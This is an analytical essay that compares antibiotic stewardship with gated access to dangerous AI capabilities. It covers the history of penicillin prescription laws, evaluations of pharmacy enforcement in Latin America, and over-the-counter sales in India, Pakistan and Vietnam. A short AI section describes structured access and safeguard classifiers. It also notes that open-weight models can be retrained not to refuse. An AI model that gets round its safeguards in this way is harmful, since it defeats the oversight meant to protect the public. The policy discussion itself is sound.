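# What antibiotic stewardship teaches about gating access to dangerous AI capabilities

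## Antibiotic resistance, prescription rules and restricted AI models

Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop their growth. Antibiotic resistance is the ability of bacteria to survive a drug that used to work against them. Resistance tends to grow with use, so each course of treatment makes the drug a little less reliable for everybody. Governments and hospitals have therefore spent about eighty years deciding who may obtain antibiotics and who must approve their use. Health officials now use the term antibiotic stewardship for organised efforts to get doctors and patients to use antibiotics only when needed, and to use the right drug at the right dose for the right length of time.

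AI developers have begun to make decisions that look similar. Some of their models can find flaws in software or help with advanced biology. These abilities are valuable to people who defend computer networks or develop vaccines, and also to people who want to break into networks or spread a disease. Restricted access to AI has only a short record, while antibiotic control has a long one that researchers have measured in many countries and that includes a good deal of failure. The question is which features of antibiotic control could work for AI models, and which would fail because they depend on something specific to drugs, pharmacies or bacteria.

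### How antibiotic use leads to resistance

Bacteria multiply by dividing, and occasionally an error in copying their DNA leaves a cell better protected against a drug. The cell may make an enzyme that breaks the drug down, for instance, or a pump that expels it. These errors occur whether or not any drug is present. Suppose an infection has grown to a billion cells, and ten of them carry such a change. The patient takes an antibiotic, which kills nearly all the others, leaving the ten with little competition for food and space. If the survivors divide once an hour, they number more than a billion after 27 hours, and nearly all of them are resistant. Usually the immune system destroys the survivors first, which is why most treatments work. But antibiotic use still gives resistant bacteria an advantage over susceptible ones, which biologists call selection pressure.

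Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928, used the effect as a laboratory tool. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945), he described adding the drug to culture plates so that susceptible microbes stopped growing and insensitive ones, such as the whooping-cough bacillus, grew unhindered. On another plate, staphylococci completely suppressed a second species wherever the penicillin did not reach, but the second species grew luxuriantly where it did. Fleming was working with different species, but the same thing happens among strains of a single species.

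A swallowed antibiotic also reaches bacteria unrelated to the illness, including the vast population in the gut, and favors the resistant ones among them. An unneeded course therefore does harm even when, as with a cold, the illness is caused by a virus that antibiotics cannot affect. In Undark's *AI Alone Won’t Solve the Problem of Antibiotic Resistance*, the infectious-disease physician Arjun Sharma describes the common forms of misuse: courses that run too long, treatment of illnesses that bacteria did not cause, and attempts to clear bacteria that live harmlessly in the body. By Sharma's reading of the research, almost a third of antibiotics go to people who do not need them.

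Resistant bacteria then spread as other bacteria do, through coughs, unwashed hands, hospital equipment, food and sewage. A person can catch them without ever having taken the drug. Resistance can also pass from one bacterium to another. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome, and a cell can pass a copy to a neighbour, sometimes of another species. Researchers in Japan had shown by the early 1960s that resistance spreads this way. A harmless gut bacterium can therefore pass resistance to a dangerous one. Because one plasmid may carry genes for resistance to several drugs, heavy use of one antibiotic can also select for resistance to others.

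Fleming gave the classic example of how one person's misuse of an antibiotic can harm someone else. He warned of a time when anyone could buy penicillin in the shops, and imagined a Mr X who treats his own sore throat with too little of it. The streptococci in his throat become resistant, he infects his wife, she develops pneumonia, penicillin fails and she dies. Fleming held Mr X responsible and drew the moral "If you use penicillin, use enough". Present-day stewardship goes further, because an adequate dose also selects for resistance and the surest way to limit resistance is to avoid unnecessary courses. But the example still illustrates what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A patient gets the whole benefit of an antibiotic, even if that is only a small chance of recovering sooner, and bears very little of the harm from resistance.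 A doctor who thinks only of that patient will weigh the benefit and harm the same way. Without outside limits, both will use more antibiotics than is good for the population.

Antibiotics also have an external benefit, since a drug that cures a contagious infection protects the patient's family. A patient who cannot get the drug may die. A restriction that simply lowers use can therefore do harm.

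### Resistance and deaths now

About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide resisted antibiotics in 2023, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). The rate was one in three in WHO's South-East Asia and Eastern Mediterranean regions and one in five in Africa (UN News, 2025). PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports that between 2018 and 2023 resistance rose in over 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO monitored, by an average of 5 to 15% a year. These rates cover only infections that a laboratory tested, so they probably overstate resistance among all infections in places where doctors send a sample only after a first treatment has failed.

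WHO associates bacterial resistance with 4.7 million deaths in 2021, the latest year with estimates, at the highest rates in sub-Saharan Africa, as reported in allAfrica's *Drug-Resistant Infections Linked to 4.7m Deaths Globally* (2026). Resistance directly caused a little over a million deaths, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). The 4.7 million includes these deaths, although the newspaper's summary presents it as additional. Epidemiologists get the smaller figure by estimating how many of the dead would have lived if the same infection had been susceptible to the drugs, and the larger by estimating how many would have lived with no infection. A *Lancet* study projects 39.1 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050, according to EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths*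 (2026), or about 1.5 million a year.

In WHO's 2026 survey, which countries fill in themselves, 173 countries had a national plan against antibiotic resistance, up from 79 in 2017. Only 22% reported both the necessary funding and full implementation. Just over half had systems to monitor antibiotic use and resistance. The others lack these systems, so they can't tell from national data whether a restriction changed anything.

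### How penicillin came under prescription

Scarcity at first limited access to penicillin. *Certification of Antibiotics*, a 1956 article by Welch, the head of the antibiotics division at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that American manufacturers made about 29 pounds of penicillin in 1943 and 860,000 pounds in 1954. The US Army paid up to $20 for 100,000 units during the war and less than two cents by late 1955.

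Britain required a doctor's prescription for penicillin from the day chemists' shops began to stock it, 1 June 1946, as *Increased Output*, a newspaper report from that May in Papers Past, announced. The Ministry of Supply had imposed the rule because the drug was scarce. By February 1947 the shortage was over, and the MP Sir John Mellor asked in Parliament why the rule remained, arguing that people should be free to follow medical opinion or disregard it (Hansard, 1947). The minister replied that the microbe becomes resistant, so there was "a real danger to patients and to others". Mellor mistakenly believed that the patient's body grows used to penicillin. If he had been right, careless use would have harmed only the user, and his case would have been strong. Another MP complained in the same debate that chemists were selling 500-unit tablets without a prescription. He called the tablets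 useless, and Fleming had feared the use of doses too weak to cure anyone.

The Penicillin Act followed later in 1947. The government's spokesman introduced it in the Lords with almost the same argument as Fleming's, that a man who took small doses might infect his wife and children with resistant germs, as Papers Past's *Sale of Penicillin* reported. In the Commons, the health minister, Aneurin Bevan, said that the experts he had consulted, including Fleming, were unanimous, and warned that quacks might sell penicillin lipstick and waistbands. According to Hansard (1947), Mellor thought it was novel to control a medicine that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug, and wanted the law to expire after five years. According to a minister's summary in Hansard (1951), the Act limited the sale, supply and administration of penicillin to doctors, dentists, veterinary surgeons and people acting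 under their direction.

Bevan deliberately left wholesale trade and exports alone, and the MP Hugh Linstead pointed out that the bill contained no specific power of enforcement. The Act could also do little about use that doctors had prescribed. According to a King's College London timeline, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found penicillin-resistant staphylococci at a rate of 30% among 100 patients at a London hospital in the year the Act passed. A year later she warned about indiscriminate use, particularly to prevent infections.

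Before the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, an American pharmacist could technically sell any drug without a prescription. Afterwards, as Mead explains, the FDA decided drug by drug, usually by asking whether a label could give a layman adequate directions for safe use. According to NDHI's *Penicillin*, the government lifted its limits on supply on 15 March 1945 and the drug reached corner pharmacies, but it is unclear how freely Americans could buy it in the late 1940s. The British minister told the Commons that America had dropped its controls and then reimposed them, but he had this second-hand. In the same debate, an MP recalled curing a sore throat in America with penicillin chewing gum. Congress settled the general rule with the Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 26 October 1951, which, as FDA summarises it, required a prescription for any drug that was habit-forming or potentially harmful.

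The two countries thus adopted similar prescription rules for different reasons. American law restricted drugs that might hurt the person taking them, while the British Act was based on harm to other people and to the drug's future usefulness. The American rule also left antibiotics in animal feed unrestricted. By Welch's figures, about a fifth of US antibiotic output in 1954 went into feed to make livestock grow faster.

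### Three controls, and how to measure them

Prescription rules at pharmacies are still the most widespread control on antibiotics. They make the doctor a gatekeeper, who decides whether to grant a request for access, and they depend on pharmacists turning away customers without a prescription. Over-the-counter sale means that a pharmacy sells antibiotics without a prescription, whether or not the law allows it.

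Hospitals need a different control because everyone who prescribes there is already qualified. Some use prior authorization, in which an expert, often an infectious-disease doctor or pharmacist, must approve a restricted drug before a patient receives it. Others use review with feedback, in which they let treatment begin, check it a day or more later, and advise the doctor to continue, change or stop it.

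Health authorities use lists of reserved drugs to identify specific antibiotics that doctors should hold back for infections that resist the usual ones, as WHO does with its Access, Watch and Reserve groups. All three controls can lead to substitution, a shift from the restricted product or channel to an unrestricted one, so a fall in sales of one drug proves little unless sales of the others are counted too.

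Researchers measure antibiotic use in defined daily doses. WHO sets this dose for each drug as the average amount an adult takes per day for the drug's main purpose. For oral amoxicillin, a common penicillin, it is 1.5 grams, so someone who takes 500 milligrams three times a day for a week uses 10.5 grams, or seven defined daily doses. To compare populations, researchers add up the doses of all antibiotics sold in a year, divide by the number of inhabitants and by 365, and multiply by 1,000. A country of ten million people with sales of 73 million doses has a rate of 20 defined daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day, roughly as if 2% of the population were taking an antibiotic each day. The measure has known faults, since children take smaller doses, unrecorded sales are left out, and the total doesn't show who needed treatment. WHO also revises the doses. In 2019 it raised the one for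 oral amoxicillin from 1 gram to 1.5, which lowered measured use of that drug by a third for the same quantity sold.

Working out what a law did to these numbers is harder than comparing the year before with the year after. Suppose use has been rising by 0.1 each month and stands at 12 when a law takes effect. It drops at once to 11, then goes on rising as before. The average for the two years before the law is about 10.8 and for the two years after it about 12.2, so a simple comparison makes the law look harmful. An interrupted time series avoids the mistake by fitting the earlier trend and asking how far the later figures depart from it:

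$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + e_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is use in month $t$, $T$ is the month in which the law takes effect, and $D_t$ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. $\beta_1$ is the existing trend, $\beta_2$ is the immediate jump, $\beta_3$ is the change in slope afterwards, and $e_t$ is the variation the model doesn't explain. In the example $\beta_2$ is −1 and $\beta_3$ is zero, so the law lowered use by one dose per 1,000 people per day and didn't change how fast it grew. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the law. A mild flu season or a price rise in the same month would look just like an effect of the law, so the better studies add a comparison series, such as a neighbouring country or a drug that the law did not cover.

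### Dual-use AI and restricted models

A dual-use AI capability is one that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software gives the same answer to an engineer who will repair the flaw and a criminal who will exploit it. Their requests may also be identical, so the developer has to judge by other information, such as who is asking and what they have asked before.

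Structured access means offering a model through a service that the developer controls, so that the developer can limit and monitor its use. Users send requests over the internet, and the model stays on the developer's computers. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 this way in 2020, and Toby Shevlane described the general idea in a 2022 paper, *Structured Access*. He wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while leaving safe uses open, and he stressed that the developer must also stop users from modifying the model to get round the limits. Tiered access is a version that lets better-vetted users do more, and developers already run such programmes for security and biology work.

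Such a service relies largely on a safeguard classifier to separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones. This is a program, usually separate from the main model, that examines requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can miss a dangerous request or block a legitimate one, and the second error is called a false refusal. Because dangerous requests are rare, false refusals can outnumber correct ones even when the classifier is accurate. If 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest, it stops 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones.

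None of this applies to an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, for example by training it not to refuse requests. The developer can no longer see the requests people make or take the copies back.

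## Latin America: enforcing prescription rules at the pharmacy counter

Many Latin American countries had prescription laws for antibiotics by the 1990s. Public clinics followed them, but private pharmacies largely sold antibiotics to customers who asked for them by name. In Mexico, about 40% of retail antibiotic sales were made without a prescription, according to *Impact of Over-the-Counter Restrictions on Antibiotic Consumption in Brazil and Mexico* (Santa-Ana-Tellez, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2013). Between 1999 and 2010, Chile, Colombia, Venezuela, Mexico and Brazil each tried to end such sales. Researchers have studied these attempts unusually closely. *Government policy interventions to reduce human antimicrobial use*, a 2019 evidence map, lists seven evaluations of prescription requirements, all from Latin America.

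### Five reforms

Chile's health ministry began restricting antibiotic sales in September 1999 (Bavestrello, Cabello and Casanova, 2002, *Impacto de medidas regulatorias en la tendencia de consumo comunitario de antibióticos*). Chile's government did more than any of the other four. Pharmacies had to keep the prescriptions they filled, inspectors visited them, a media campaign explained the change, and pharmacists helped design the scheme. The reform also took antibiotics off a list of medicines that earned pharmacy staff sales incentives, so staff no longer lost money by turning a customer away. These details come from *Assessing the impact of law enforcement to reduce over-the-counter (OTC) sales* (Jacobs, Robertson and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review of 15 studies from ten countries. In *Analysing policy interventions to prohibit over-the-counter antibiotic sales*, Wirtz, Herrera-Patino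 and colleagues (2013) estimated that Chilean sales immediately fell by 5.56 defined daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day (hereafter "doses"), more than a third of the 14.5 baseline.

Part of the gain later disappeared. Sales stayed low until 2002, then rose from 7.57 doses to 9.91 by 2008. Jacobs and colleagues describe the 2008 level as similar to the one before the reform, but that doesn't fit their own baseline of 14.5. If the two series are comparable, Chile had lost about a third of its improvement. The usual explanation is that the campaign ran only before and during the launch, and that the work with pharmacists also lapsed. This is plausible but untested. The study that recorded the rebound had no comparison series, so it can't separate the effect of fading enforcement from that of, say, rising incomes.

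Colombia changed the rules in 2005, but only in Bogotá. A public information campaign ran before and during the change, but Jacobs and colleagues found no report of inspections or of pharmacies having to keep prescriptions. Wirtz and colleagues estimated a drop of 1.00 dose, from a baseline of about 8. That figure appears to be national, and Bogotá has roughly a sixth of Colombia's people, so if the rule alone caused the drop, use in the capital must have fallen by about 6 doses. That would be a larger cut than Chile's, with no known inspections, so something else probably lowered Colombian sales at about the same time.

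Venezuela's 2006 rule covered only macrolides, quinolones, third-generation cephalosporins, a few related drugs and the tuberculosis drug rifampicin. Pharmacies had to keep the prescriptions, but there is no record of inspections, and the government penalized no pharmacies and ran no campaign. Total sales rose from about 10 doses in 2003 to 15.4 in 2008, and the rule changed neither the level of sales nor how fast they were rising.

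Researchers have offered two explanations. Customers may have switched to penicillins, which stayed on open sale and whose use rose sharply, or pharmacies may have ignored the rule. If customers had switched, sales of the restricted drugs should have fallen while sales of the others rose. But Rivas and Alonso (2011), in *Regulación de la dispensación de medicamentos y su efecto en el consumo*, found no significant change in either group, which points to weak enforcement. They also found that Venezuelans used twice as much of the unrestricted drugs as of the restricted ones, both before and after the rule, so even full compliance would have affected only a third of the market.

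Mexico had a prescription law that it did not enforce, and Wirtz and colleagues found no change there up to 2009. During that year's swine flu epidemic, people treated themselves with antibiotics and saw a doctor only after developing life-threatening complications, which the government used to justify a new regulation. From 25 August 2010, pharmacies had to keep and register every antibiotic prescription, and owners who did not comply faced fines and the loss of their licence. The government told the public about the rule but ran no campaign on when antibiotics help.

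Brazil followed on 29 November 2010, after hospital infections with a highly resistant strain of *Klebsiella* had killed patients. Its regulator, ANVISA, announced regular inspections but ran no public campaign. Pharmacies had to demand a prescription for every antibiotic and keep a copy. If customers simply took their prescriptions home, they could reuse them at another pharmacy, and inspectors would have no record to check. With copies on file, inspectors can compare the number of packs sold with the number of prescriptions, though there were anecdotal reports that this checking worked badly. In April 2013 ANVISA added antibiotics to its electronic register of controlled substances, to which pharmacies must report their sales.

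| Reform | Rule | Inspection | Public information | Immediate change in private sales (doses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1999 | Pharmacy keeps the prescription | Yes | Campaign before and during launch | −5.56 |
| Colombia, 2005 | Prescription required, Bogotá only | None reported | Campaign before and during launch | −1.00 |
| Venezuela, 2006 | Pharmacy keeps the prescription, some drug groups only | No record of any | None | None |
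| Mexico, 2010 | Pharmacy keeps and registers the prescription | Yes, with fines | News of the rule only | −1.17 |
| Brazil, 2010 | Pharmacy keeps a copy | Yes | None | −1.35 |

### Brazil and Mexico compared

The figures for Mexico and Brazil come from Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues, who applied the same method to both countries, whose rules began three months apart. They obtained quarterly retail sales of oral and injectable antibiotics, in kilograms, from the market-research company IMS Health for January 2007 to June 2012. They converted the kilograms into defined daily doses and fitted an interrupted time series, leaving out the quarter in which each rule began. They used drugs for high blood pressure as a comparison because economic growth would also affect their sales but the rules did not cover them. The data cover only the private sector, but the team divided by each country's whole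 population, so national use was higher than these figures.

When the rule took effect, use dropped immediately by similar amounts in both countries, 1.35 doses in Brazil and 1.17 in Mexico, with no significant change in slope in either. Over the whole period, however, use rose by 49% in Brazil, from 5.7 doses to 8.5, and fell by 29% in Mexico, from 10.5 to 7.5. These totals alone would suggest that the rule worked in Mexico and failed in Brazil, but they also reflect earlier trends. Mexican use had been falling since the late 1990s, while Brazilian use had been growing and continued to grow after the drop. Brazilian growth averaged 0.18 doses a quarter over the period, so it took a little under two years to cancel the drop.

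The finding about slopes is much weaker than the finding about levels. The Brazilian data include only six quarters after the rule, and the model had to estimate both a new seasonal pattern and a new slope from them. It could easily have missed a real change in growth.

The results by drug class give some idea of who stopped buying.

| Drug class | Brazil: immediate change (doses) | Mexico: immediate change (doses) |
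|---|---|---|
| Penicillins | −0.64 | −0.86 |
| Macrolides | −0.47 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Sulfonamides | −0.41 | −0.17 (borderline, p = 0.07) |
| Tetracyclines | −0.26 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Quinolones | −0.17 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Others | −0.16 (not significant) | +0.13 (not significant) |

Penicillins, the antibiotics Mexicans most often took on their own initiative, account for most of the drop in Mexico. Unnecessary use also seems to have fallen. Colds and flu, which antibiotics don't treat, are most common in winter, so a high winter peak in sales suggests unnecessary use. In a later analysis, the same team found that the gap between winter and summer penicillin sales shrank by 36% in Mexico, from 1.1 doses to 0.7, but did not change significantly in Brazil.

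Some of the recorded growth in Brazil came from a change in the survey rather than a real increase. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating pharmaceutical policies using cross-national comparisons and time series analysis*, Santa Ana Tellez (2016) reports that IMS Health added 96 Brazilian wholesalers to its survey during 2009 without correcting earlier years. By the last quarter of 2009, the added wholesalers had raised recorded sales of anti-infective drugs by 14%. If they contributed the same share in 2012, they explain more than a third of the rise from 5.7 doses to 8.5.

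The added wholesalers may also have exaggerated the effect of the law. They made sales before the law appear to grow faster than they did, so the model measures the drop from a projection that is too high. The thesis recommends using sales of blood-pressure drugs to correct for this, but the correction is only partial because the new wholesalers raised recorded sales of cardiovascular drugs by just 8.5%.

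### Which drugs and which regions in Brazil

*The Impact of Restricting Over-the-Counter Sales of Antimicrobial Drugs* (Moura, Boszczowski and colleagues, 2015) used monthly IMS data on oral antibiotics from 2008 to 2012. It found a larger drop in private pharmacies, 1.87 doses, and slower growth afterwards, at 0.03 doses a month compared with 0.08 before. With 25 months of data after the law, the study could detect a change of slope that quarterly data might hide, though the new wholesalers may account for part of the apparent slowdown. Public clinics and pharmacies had always required a prescription, and their sales did not change when the law came in, so a mild winter or a shortage is unlikely to have caused the drop.

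The change in sales varied widely between regions. Sales fell by 16% in the Southeast and 13% in the South, the richest parts of the country, but by only 7% in the North and 3% in the Northeast, and they rose by 2% in the Mid-West. They fell by 19% in the state capitals but rose by 0.8% elsewhere. Sales had fallen in every region in 2011, but the decline lasted only in the South and Southeast.

Moura and colleagues suspect that inspectors visit the richer regions more often and that small-town pharmacies kept selling antibiotics without prescriptions. They also note that poorer Brazilians rely more on the public system, where the law changed nothing, and that many small towns lack doctors, so people go to the pharmacy for medical advice. The study has no data on inspections, and its results don't show which of these explanations is right. The shortage of doctors is the most worrying one,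 because strictly enforcing the rule in a town without a doctor would leave some people with bacterial infections untreated.

Sales fell most for drugs that ordinary people know by name. Sales of azithromycin, penicillin, norfloxacin and cotrimoxazole, familiar antibiotics for sore throats, coughs and urinary infections, each fell by about 15%. Sales of quinolones, which are broad-spectrum antibiotics, kept rising as a group. The increase came from two newer quinolones, levofloxacin and moxifloxacin, which emergency doctors like because patients take them once a day.

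In a study of 3,000 pharmacies, summarised by Jacobs and colleagues, Lopes-Júnior and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern. Sales of tetracyclines, sulfonamides, macrolides and penicillins fell by 20 to 30%, while fluoroquinolone sales seemed to rise. The study compared only the years before and after the law, so its percentages don't account for earlier trends. Customers who now had to see a doctor may have been prescribed a stronger drug than the one they used to buy, but quinolone sales were already growing before the law, so the law may not have caused the rise.

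*Country data on AMR in Brazil* (Torumkuney, Nijhara and colleagues, 2022), a review by staff of the drug company GSK, cites an estimate that 46% of Brazilian antibiotic sales were made without a prescription before 2010. If the law had ended all those sales and nobody had gone to a doctor instead, total sales would have fallen by almost half. Santa Ana Tellez puts the immediate fall at 13%. Most of the non-prescription purchases must therefore have continued or been replaced by prescribed ones. Sales figures don't distinguish between the two, so we can't tell from them how much self-medication the law stopped.

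Some customers evidently switched to other medicines. As antibiotic sales dropped, sales of painkillers and anti-inflammatory drugs jumped by 1.1 doses in Mexico and 1.9 in Brazil, and Mexicans also bought more cough and cold medicine. Santa Ana Tellez treats this as an unintended effect and warns that heavy use of anti-inflammatories can cause stomach bleeding. But the substitution probably did more good than harm, because paracetamol is a better choice than an antibiotic for someone with a cold and does not select for resistant bacteria.

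### Doctors' offices beside Mexican pharmacies

To keep their customers, Mexican pharmacies opened low-cost doctors' offices inside the shop or next door, and sent people who asked for antibiotics there to get a prescription. Market consultants had recommended the offices "to avoid losses from antibiotics sales", Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues report. According to studies they cite, the offices grew in number after the 2010 rule and soon treated about 10% of Mexicans who sought medical care. Patients there received more medicines than patients elsewhere, but that count includes every kind of medicine, so it doesn't show how often the doctors prescribed antibiotics. In 2013 Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues still had no evidence on this, but thought the offices' antibiotic prescriptions had probably replaced part of the earlier sales without a prescription.

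The objection to the offices is that they turned the rule into a formality. The rule depends on a gatekeeper who gains nothing by saying yes, but a doctor whose office exists to support a pharmacy's sales does gain, much like the doctors in South Korea and China who sold drugs themselves. A patient with a cold can still go home with amoxicillin, and the pharmacy has a prescription on file that satisfies the inspector.

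But the offices also gave people access to a doctor. Nearly 80% of Mexicans had public insurance, yet public institutions fell short on access, capacity and quality. Before 2010 many people got advice from pharmacy staff, most of whom had no professional training in medicines. Even a hurried doctor can recognise pneumonia and send the patient to hospital. Late diagnosis was the harm the government had cited when it introduced the rule. Doctors can also prescribe a painkiller instead of an antibiotic, which may be one reason painkiller sales rose.

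The sales data are indirect evidence that the rule still had some effect. Total sales and the winter peak in penicillins both fell, which would not have happened if the offices had given an antibiotic to everyone who used to buy one. But the effect may have been fading. With data up to early 2013, Santa Ana Tellez estimated an initial drop of 1.53 doses in Mexico, followed by a change in slope of +0.11 doses a quarter. At that rate, sales would have returned to their earlier path after 14 quarters, in the first half of 2014. Either a growing number of offices or pharmacies gradually ceasing to ask for prescriptions would produce this pattern.

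Something similar may have happened in the Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority part of Bosnia and Herzegovina. Researchers sent people posing as customers with a urinary infection into pharmacies, and the share of pharmacies that sold them an antibiotic without a prescription fell from 58% in 2010 to 18.5% in 2015. Total antibiotic sales in the country hardly changed, from 17.6 doses to 16.8, so a government that measured only pharmacies' compliance would have overestimated its success. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that more patients were getting prescriptions from doctors.

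### Campaigns, inspections and fines

Jacobs and colleagues conclude that enforcement works best when a government combines several measures and sustains them. Chile used the most measures and saw the largest effect, while Venezuela used among the fewest and saw no effect. In Azerbaijan, inspectors explained the rule to pharmacists, and the government repeated its media campaign every April and November. Antibiotic use there fell from 17.1 doses in 2011 to 8.0 in 2015, according to import records. In North Macedonia, the share of children taking antibiotics with a prescription rose from 89% to 95% after a media campaign, but the gain had faded a year later, even though the government had introduced fines by then.

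This evidence is suggestive but thin. Each government chose its own package, and a government that runs campaigns and consults pharmacists probably also enforces the law more seriously in other ways. The Azerbaijani study has no trend from before the reform, so it can't show what would have happened without it. The review also doesn't settle whether fines matter. Azerbaijan's inspectors imposed none, while a standard explanation for Venezuela's null result is that it punished no one.

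Brazil fits the theory poorly, because it ran no campaign and did not educate pharmacists, but its sales fell at least as much as Mexico's. The Brazilian rule covered every antibiotic nationwide, required pharmacies to keep a written record and carried a credible threat of inspection, which neither Colombia nor Venezuela could match. Those features may be enough for an immediate effect. It is harder to tell whether a campaign makes the effect last, because Chile is the only one of the five countries with a published record running nearly a decade after the change.

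### Resistance

Only one of the 15 studies in the review, Mattos and colleagues (2017), measured resistance. It compared resistance in *E. coli* from outpatients' urine cultures at one Brazilian teaching hospital between 2009 and 2015 with antibiotic sales at drugstores in the same metropolitan area. Sales fell after the law, but resistance kept rising for every class of drug except nitrofurans and folate pathway inhibitors, the group that includes cotrimoxazole. The study did not test statistically whether sales and resistance moved together, and data from one hospital are weak evidence about a country of 200 million people. The law also lowered sales only temporarily, so a large effect on resistance was unlikely.

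*Regulación de la dispensación de antibióticos en Venezuela y resistencia bacteriana* (Gomes De Andrade and Alonso, 2013) examined resistance after the Venezuelan rule. That rule had not changed sales, so resistance trends after it could show little about what a working restriction would do. Mexico has no national network for monitoring resistance, according to *Country data on AMR in Mexico* (Torumkuney, de la Torre and colleagues, 2022), another review mostly by GSK staff.

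Jacobs and colleagues argue that resistance is not the best measure of these laws, because it also depends on sanitation, clean water and health spending. That is a good reason for caution in attributing a change in resistance to a law. But slowing resistance was a main purpose of the laws, and the Latin American studies don't establish whether they did so. Finland, Sweden and Britain have far better records of what happens to resistance when antibiotic use falls.

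## India, Pakistan and Vietnam: prescription laws that pharmacies ignore

India, Pakistan and Vietnam all require a prescription for antibiotics, but most pharmacies in all three will sell them without one. Pharmacies in Brazil and Mexico did much the same until those countries began enforcing their laws in 2010. Officials in India and Pakistan have more often restated their rules than enforced them, though a recent campaign in the southern Indian state of Kerala is an exception.

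### Researchers posing as customers

Pharmacists don't reliably admit to breaking the law. After a programme of inspections and training in Vietnam, only 20% of pharmacists said in a survey that they would sell the antibiotic cefalexin without a prescription. Jacobs and colleagues report that in a similar trial in Hanoi, 56% of pharmacies still sold it to researchers who asked for it.

The Hanoi trial used simulated customers, who are researchers visiting pharmacies whose staff don't know they are being studied. Each researcher follows a script, describing a sore throat or a child's diarrhoea or asking for a drug by name, and afterwards writes down what the staff asked and sold. Many scripts describe a cold or mild diarrhoea, which rarely calls for an antibiotic, so selling one is usually both illegal and useless.

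*Global access to antibiotics without prescription in community pharmacies* (Auta, Hadi and colleagues, 2018) pooled 38 studies from 24 countries, with about 8,000 encounters. All but three of the studies used people posing as customers. Pharmacies supplied an antibiotic without a prescription in 62% of encounters. The rate was 78% when the customer asked for an antibiotic and 58% when the customer only described symptoms. A 2023 review of 162 studies from 52 countries put the overall rate at 63.4% and found no improvement over two decades.

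The averages conceal very large differences, even within one country, as these studies from the review by Auta and colleagues show.

| Place | What the customer described | Encounters | Antibiotic supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pune, India | Respiratory infection or diarrhoea | 263 | 94% |
| Puducherry, India | Respiratory infection or gastroenteritis | 120 | 73% |
| Ujjain, India | Child with diarrhoea | 164 | 40% |
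| Pakistan | Respiratory infection | 371 | 57% |
| Vietnam | Child with respiratory infection or gastroenteritis | 150 | 87% |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | Sexually transmitted disease | 295 | 82% |

The reviewers estimate that 99% of the variation between studies reflects real differences in place, script or method rather than chance, so a pooled rate is a poor guide to any particular country. The rate also counts encounters rather than drugs, so a shop with ten customers a day can count as much as one with five hundred. Pharmacists sell more readily to people they know, according to *Global restriction of the over-the-counter sale of antimicrobials* (Llor, Benkő and Bjerrum, 2024). The researchers are strangers, so the method may understate what regular customers can get.

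Even antibiotics in WHO's Reserve group, the most closely guarded, are easy to buy without a prescription in Pakistan. In *Sale of WHO AWaRe groups antibiotics without a prescription in Pakistan*, simulated customers asked for specific antibiotics on 353 visits, and sellers refused 11 times. Sixty-seven of the requests were for Reserve drugs, so even if all 11 refusals were among them, 56 succeeded.

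### India's Schedule H1

India already required prescriptions for antibiotics under Schedule H of its drug rules, but pharmacies sold almost all of them without one. The government passed a stricter schedule for all antibiotics in 2011, ran into difficulties in many states, and replaced it in 2013 with a narrower one, Schedule H1, which took effect on 1 March 2014. *Antibiotic Resistance in India* (Laxminarayan and Chaudhury, 2016) reports that the new schedule's 46 drugs include 24 antibiotics, among them third- and fourth-generation cephalosporins, carbapenems, newer fluoroquinolones and tuberculosis drugs. Ordinary penicillins stayed under Schedule H.

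A pharmacist who sells an H1 drug must record the patient's identity, the prescriber's contact details, and the drug and quantity in a separate register, and keep the register for three years in case a drug inspector makes a surprise visit. Brazilian pharmacies must keep a copy of the prescription. The Indian register is easier to falsify because the pharmacist writes it, though an inspector could contact the doctors listed in it.

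*The impact of stringent prescription-only antimicrobial sale regulation (Schedule H1) in India* (Farooqui, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2020) fits an interrupted time series to monthly private-sector sales from 2008 to 2018. Sales fell sharply in the six months between the rule's announcement and its start, probably because suppliers were withdrawing packs to relabel them, and the analysis leaves those months out. The abstract reports an immediate 10% drop in sales of H1 drugs, followed by a sustained decline of 9% compared with the earlier trend.

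Both numbers look stronger than they are. The estimated change in trend is −0.009 a month on a logarithmic scale, which is 0.9%, not 9%. Sales had been growing by about 0.8% a month, so the model implies that growth stopped, not that sales fell steeply. The abstract gives the 10% drop a p-value of 0.007, but that value comes from a simpler model that estimated an 8% drop. When the team corrected for the similarity between one month's sales and the next, the p-value was 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

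Comparing H1 sales with sales of diabetes drugs, which the rule did not cover, weakens the result further. Relative to diabetes drugs, H1 sales rose by 16% when the rule began and then grew 0.5% a month more slowly than before. Neither change was statistically significant.

The yearly totals suggest that the slowdown began before the government announced the rule, because growth in H1 sales had already fallen from 14% in 2010 to 7% in 2012. A model that extends a straight line from those years will overestimate later growth and therefore the rule's effect. H1 drugs also made up 36% of all antimicrobial sales in both 2012 and 2018. If the rule had turned buyers away from these drugs in particular, their share should have fallen.

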